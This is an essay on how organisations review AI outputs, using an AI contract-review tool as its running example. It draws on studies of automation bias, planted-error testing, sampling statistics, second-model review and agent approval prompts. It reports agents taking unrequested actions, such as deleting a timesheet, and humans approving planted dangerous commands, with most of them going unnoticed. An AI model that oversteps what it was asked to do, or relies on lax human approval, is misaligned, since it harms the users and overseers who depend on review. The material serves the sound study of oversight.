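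Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders with 70 doctors. Doctors who answered before consulting the AI scored 82%, and those who had it from the start scored 85%, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), so anything that drew doctors towards its answer was likely to help them in this trial.

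Doctors in the trial who answered first then pasted their answers into the AI, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. The researchers saw signs in the transcripts that its analysis was not independent. A lawyer who wants an independent second opinion from an AI should therefore keep her own answer out of the prompt.

Writing down an answer first doesn't remove the AI's influence either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made an estimate, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the pathologist's initial estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. The AI's estimate influenced the pathologists whether or not it was better.

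The surest benefit of recording a reviewer's answers before and after she sees the AI's may be that the firm can count how often the AI corrected her mistakes and how often it misled her. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* used such records to show that people reading X-rays gained 13.4 points of accuracy when the AI was right and lost 4.8 points when it was wrong, while students lost 9.6 points when it was wrong.

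Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion takes extra work, which Buçinca's participants disliked, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM, though professionals in medicine and law may tolerate it better. Answering first for all forty findings in a contract report would mean reviewing the contract without AI, so a lawyer can realistically do it only for the few terms that could ruin her client.

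### Searching for what is missing

To find omissions, reviewers need to start from the contract instead of the AI's report. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. Omissions can also be more common than hallucinations. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries with an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%.

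Lawyers differ in whether they look for omissions. Enguehard and colleagues asked four lawyers how they review another lawyer's work. One compares each sentence of the answer with the corresponding part of the contract. A reviewer using this method would approve the clause 14.2 report. Another also checks the citations, then searches the whole contract for keywords, which would probably turn up the cap, and finally scrolls through the contract again. A third reads the whole contract and considers how its provisions interact, which would help her see that the schedule overrides the clause.

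This method best fits the running example but has the least direct evidence behind it, which comes from four descriptions of working habits and not a trial. It takes little time if the lawyer searches for only a handful of terms. Keyword searches fail when a contract uses unexpected words. For instance, the schedule might limit "the Supplier's total financial exposure" and never mention liability, so she should also read the headings of every attachment.

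### Planting known errors

A company can't tell how many errors its reviewers miss unless it already knows where some errors are. Airports solve this problem with X-ray software that plants images of guns or explosives in the scans of passengers' bags and notifies the screener immediately if she spots one. A screener whose monthly score falls below the standard must take remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. The planted images also make threats less rare, which matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

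A law firm could measure its catch rate the same way. Suppose it plants 60 errors over a year and its lawyers catch 36. The catch rate is 60%, and with 95% confidence the true rate lies between about 47% and 72%. That is precise enough to show whether review works, but not to rank individual lawyers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) similarly proposes that companies that supervise AI agents measure the share of planted flaws that neither the AI monitors nor the staff identify.

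A firm that tests reviewers by planting errors should copy mistakes its tool has really made, including omissions, because planting misspelt party names won't show whether reviewers notice when the tool has missed a schedule. For example, the firm could take a report that correctly mentions a liability cap, delete that finding and see whether the reviewer restores it. The software must also hold each approval until it has revealed and reversed the planted error, or a false finding could reach a client.

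Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, suggests sharing the results anonymously with the whole team. That seems wise, since fear of blame can lead reviewers to override correct findings.

### Checking a random sample

Planted errors measure the reviewers. To measure the tool, a company can have someone carefully check a random sample of its outputs. Suppose she checks 300 and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

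p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. A shortcut for any sample without errors is to divide three by its size.

Even if a sample of 300 outputs contains no errors, a tool that makes 40,000 judgements a year could still make almost 400 errors in that time. An error that occurs once in 1,000 outputs will be absent from a sample of 300 about 74% of the time, and it may be the one that costs £1.95 million. If only 15 of the 300 outputs came from contracts with an overriding schedule, the error rate for such contracts could be as high as 18%.

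The calculation assumes that the checker never misses an error. If she catches only half of them, the limit rises to about 2%. It also assumes that she drew the findings independently, but 300 findings from eight contracts are closer to a sample of eight. A sample of reported findings also excludes any clause that the tool failed to report, so to measure omissions she has to sample whole contracts and read them from beginning to end, at perhaps three hours each.

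### Sending only some cases to a person

Many companies would prefer that people check only the outputs most likely to be wrong. Enguehard and colleagues had a second AI model score answers about contracts, and sent lawyers only those that scored below a threshold. This cut review time by up to 50% on their own contracts and up to 30% on a public set. Most of the researchers work for Robin AI, which sells contract software. The time savings also don't show that the answers the lawyers never saw were right.

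How much work this saves depends on whether the system can distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's, a difference that a buyer comparing only accuracy would have missed.

The weakness of this approach is that confident errors never reach a person. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of food assistance payments in the United States. When staff reviewed only the cases that AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions met the target for reducing errors, even assuming that the AI found every error it was capable of detecting, because it could not detect some kinds of error at all. When staff also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 27 jurisdictions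 met the target. These results are simulated, but the same reasoning applies to contracts. If a tool never received Schedule 3, nothing in its input would lead it to flag clause 14.2 as uncertain.

A company can avoid relying on confidence alone by also sending people the cases where a mistake would have serious consequences. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates when checking is worthwhile, using an AI reviewer of company accounts. Checking all nine lines of a statement took 27 minutes and a missed error wasted ten hours (600 minutes), so a full check was worthwhile if the chance of an error exceeded 27/600, or 4.5%. A single lookup took a ninth of the effort of a full check but caught about a third of the planted errors, because the reviewer tended to look where an error was most likely. A lawyer with ten minutes should similarly spend them on the liability terms rather than the first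 quarter of the report.

### Adding a second reviewer

Two reviewers who work independently, with catch rates c₁ and c₂, together catch 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) of the errors. Two lawyers who each catch 60% would together catch 84%. The gain is small for omissions. If each lawyer catches 10% of them, the pair catches 19%. Pairs do worse than this when one reviewer relies on the other. *Flow-by-Flow* mentions a case in which neither the lawyer who filed invented authorities nor the trial judge caught them. The judge's order relied on them, and an appeal court later vacated it.

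An AI model is a cheaper second reviewer, and some evidence suggests it should be a different model from the first reviewer. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?* with 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. The two models still found many of the same errors, since independent reviewers with the same individual scores would have found about 64%.

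The mixed pairs may have found more errors because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, rather than because the two models differed. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4% of the errors on the pieces where that comparison was possible, and the mixed pair's lead over them was not statistically significant. The headline figures also come from one of three rounds. Across all three, the mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and the Claude pairs between 30.0% and 42.7%. Song's software matched findings to errors by location and keywords, and nobody checked the results by hand. The material was in Korean, but many of Claude's reviews were in English, which may have lowered its score.

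The better pair still missed 65 of the 150 errors. Its two reviewers also produced many findings that matched no planted error. Some of these may have been real defects, but a person would have to check each one. Both models did poorly on missing functionality, the category closest to an omitted clause. GPT-5.4 found 21% of those errors in a single review when it also had the original requirements, and Claude found 19% without the requirements.

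Other AI reviewers have done much worse. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in computer science papers, and two open models found 12.1% of them. Telling the models to cross-check the numbers and figures raised this to 22.2%. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway. Both models are well behind the current best, but with results ranging from 12% here to 71% in Litvak, a company has to test the reviewer it plans to use.

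An AI reviewer can also replace correct choices with worse ones. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) had two small open models review choices between seven options. When the reviewer's recommendation was automatically binding, each model replaced 85 of 96 correct choices with worse ones. Ali then let a recommendation take effect only if the reviewer supplied evidence, which ordinary software could check, that the original choice broke a rule and the new one did not. Under this rule, the reviewers replaced no correct choices with worse ones. However, they could no longer improve choices that obeyed the rules but weren't the best available, which they had done well on one set of tasks.

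For contracts, this suggests that the second model should be allowed to reopen a finding only by quoting a passage that conflicts with it, and should not be allowed to rewrite the finding. A lawyer can quickly check the quoted passage. Both models must also receive the complete contract.

### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents can send emails, delete files and accept terms, so their makers often add a confirmation prompt before each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these prompts. That rate alone could mean that nearly all the actions are safe, but users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they do disagree when they have something substantial to read.

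Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous action by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study and replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. Testers refused only six of the commands it let through, so adding a person to the automated check would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

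Anthropic was testing its own product, and people may take more care with their own files than with a stranger's test project. Its announcement also includes no figure for how often the check blocked harmless commands in this test. Still, a catch rate of 13.6% is so low that human review would probably look weak even after allowing for these objections. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

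One remedy is to ask people to review fewer actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. The gate always blocks the most dangerous actions, automatically allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person for review.

People don't necessarily answer prompts more carefully when they get fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

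| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| An AI model allowed some actions and asked about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The person set rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

People who set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" 81% of the time, and approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some of these were harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. But across all three groups, people approved 42% of the prompts to permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked the assistant to do. Yan assigned some late recruits only to the group that set rules, so the comparison between groups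 is not fully randomised.

The content of an approval prompt may matter as much as its frequency. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that users' review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files (some reports involved both). A contract agent could read, compare and draft without interruption, and ask for approval only before it sends a proposal or accepts terms. The prompt "Accept a £50,000 limit on the supplier's liability for data breaches?" would then give the manager a reason to refuse that "Accept the agreement?" would not, provided the agent had found the limit.

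### Should routine review continue when the AI is better?

If reviewers are less accurate than the AI, having them check every output may do more harm than good. The most striking evidence for this is Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

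Physicians checking the system on the very hard cases would have to catch its wrong diagnoses at almost five times the rate at which they changed correct ones to break even, according to the formula for errors after review. If they changed 10% of its correct diagnoses, they would need to catch 49% of its errors. That would be hard for physicians who solved only 36% of the cases themselves, although a doctor may recognise that a diagnosis is wrong and order another test without knowing the right one. The study measured neither rate, because it compared the system with physicians working separately.

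The argument that somebody has to be responsible supports giving a named person the power to stop the system and hear complaints, but it is a weak argument for having someone approve every output. Air Canada was responsible for its chatbot's answer even though no employee had approved it. In some fields, the law does require human involvement.

Unusual cases are a better argument for human review. A high average score is little evidence of how a system will handle patients or contracts unlike those in the test, and a person may know something that isn't in any document. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so testing before release can't replace supervising the agent while it works. But people easily miss rare errors, so reviewing every case is an inefficient way to find the unusual ones. Someone who checks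 a few deliberately chosen cases may have a better chance of noticing what is strange about them.

Some also fear that people will lose the skill to review at all. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who treat AI as an answer machine may not learn to generate and revise diagnoses themselves, though the warnings it cites come largely from opinion pieces and surveys. The concern is plausible for junior lawyers, who have traditionally learned by reading contracts. Keeping routine approval wouldn't help them much, because someone who clicks through forty green findings isn't practising contract review. They would learn more from reading some contracts in full without the tool, which would also give the company its random sample.

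So there is a reasonable case for dropping routine review where a company has measured both the tool and its reviewers, can reverse mistakes, and keeps checking a sample. Companies will be tempted to drop it sooner. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told American Banker that running agents and people together costs more, citing loan documents that an agent prepares in three minutes and a person takes 11 hours to verify. Nobody has published a catch rate for contracts, so a company that removed people from high-value reviews would be guessing at the effect on errors.

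### A design for the supply contract

Suppose a company reviews 1,000 contracts a year with an AI tool, and its lawyers cost £200 an hour. It classes 200 of the contracts as high-stakes by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the tool's confidence. For example, the rule might cover contracts where the supplier will hold personal data or where the playbook requires unlimited liability. The times and software prices in the table are assumptions, which a company should replace with its own figures.

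| Step | How many | Cost each | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software confirms that the tool received every attachment, and a different model looks for conflicting passages | 1,000 contracts | £5 | £5,000 |
| A lawyer spends an hour on each high-stakes contract | 200 contracts | £200 | £40,000 |
| A lawyer spends nine minutes on the yellow and red findings, and any conflicts, in each routine contract | 800 contracts | £30 | £24,000 |
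| A lawyer reads a random sample of routine contracts in full, without the tool | 60 contracts | £600 | £36,000 |
| A lawyer prepares planted errors for the high-stakes reviews | 50 errors | £100 | £5,000 |
| **Total** | | | **£110,000** |

Reading every contract in full would cost £600,000. Spending half an hour on each report and its citations would cost £100,000, but reviewers would pass the quotation from clause 14.2 every time. If a missed cap has an expected cost of £97,500, as calculated earlier, the design recovers its extra £10,000 by catching one more such cap every nine years.

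Most of the remaining risk is in the routine contracts. If reviewers find no serious omission in the 60 they read in full, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 5% of routine contracts contain one. Lowering that limit to 1% would mean reading 300 in full and would cost £180,000, which is hard to justify unless the routine contracts are worth more than the company thinks.

In the high-stakes hour, the lawyer works for the first 30 minutes without opening the report. She reads the order-of-precedence clause, looks through the headings of every attachment, searches all the documents for the five most expensive terms in the playbook, and writes down what she finds. She then spends 20 minutes comparing her notes with the report and ten on the second model's objections. To approve the contract, she must enter the maximum the company could recover after a data breach and the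 provision that sets it. For this contract, the correct entry is "£50,000, Schedule 3".
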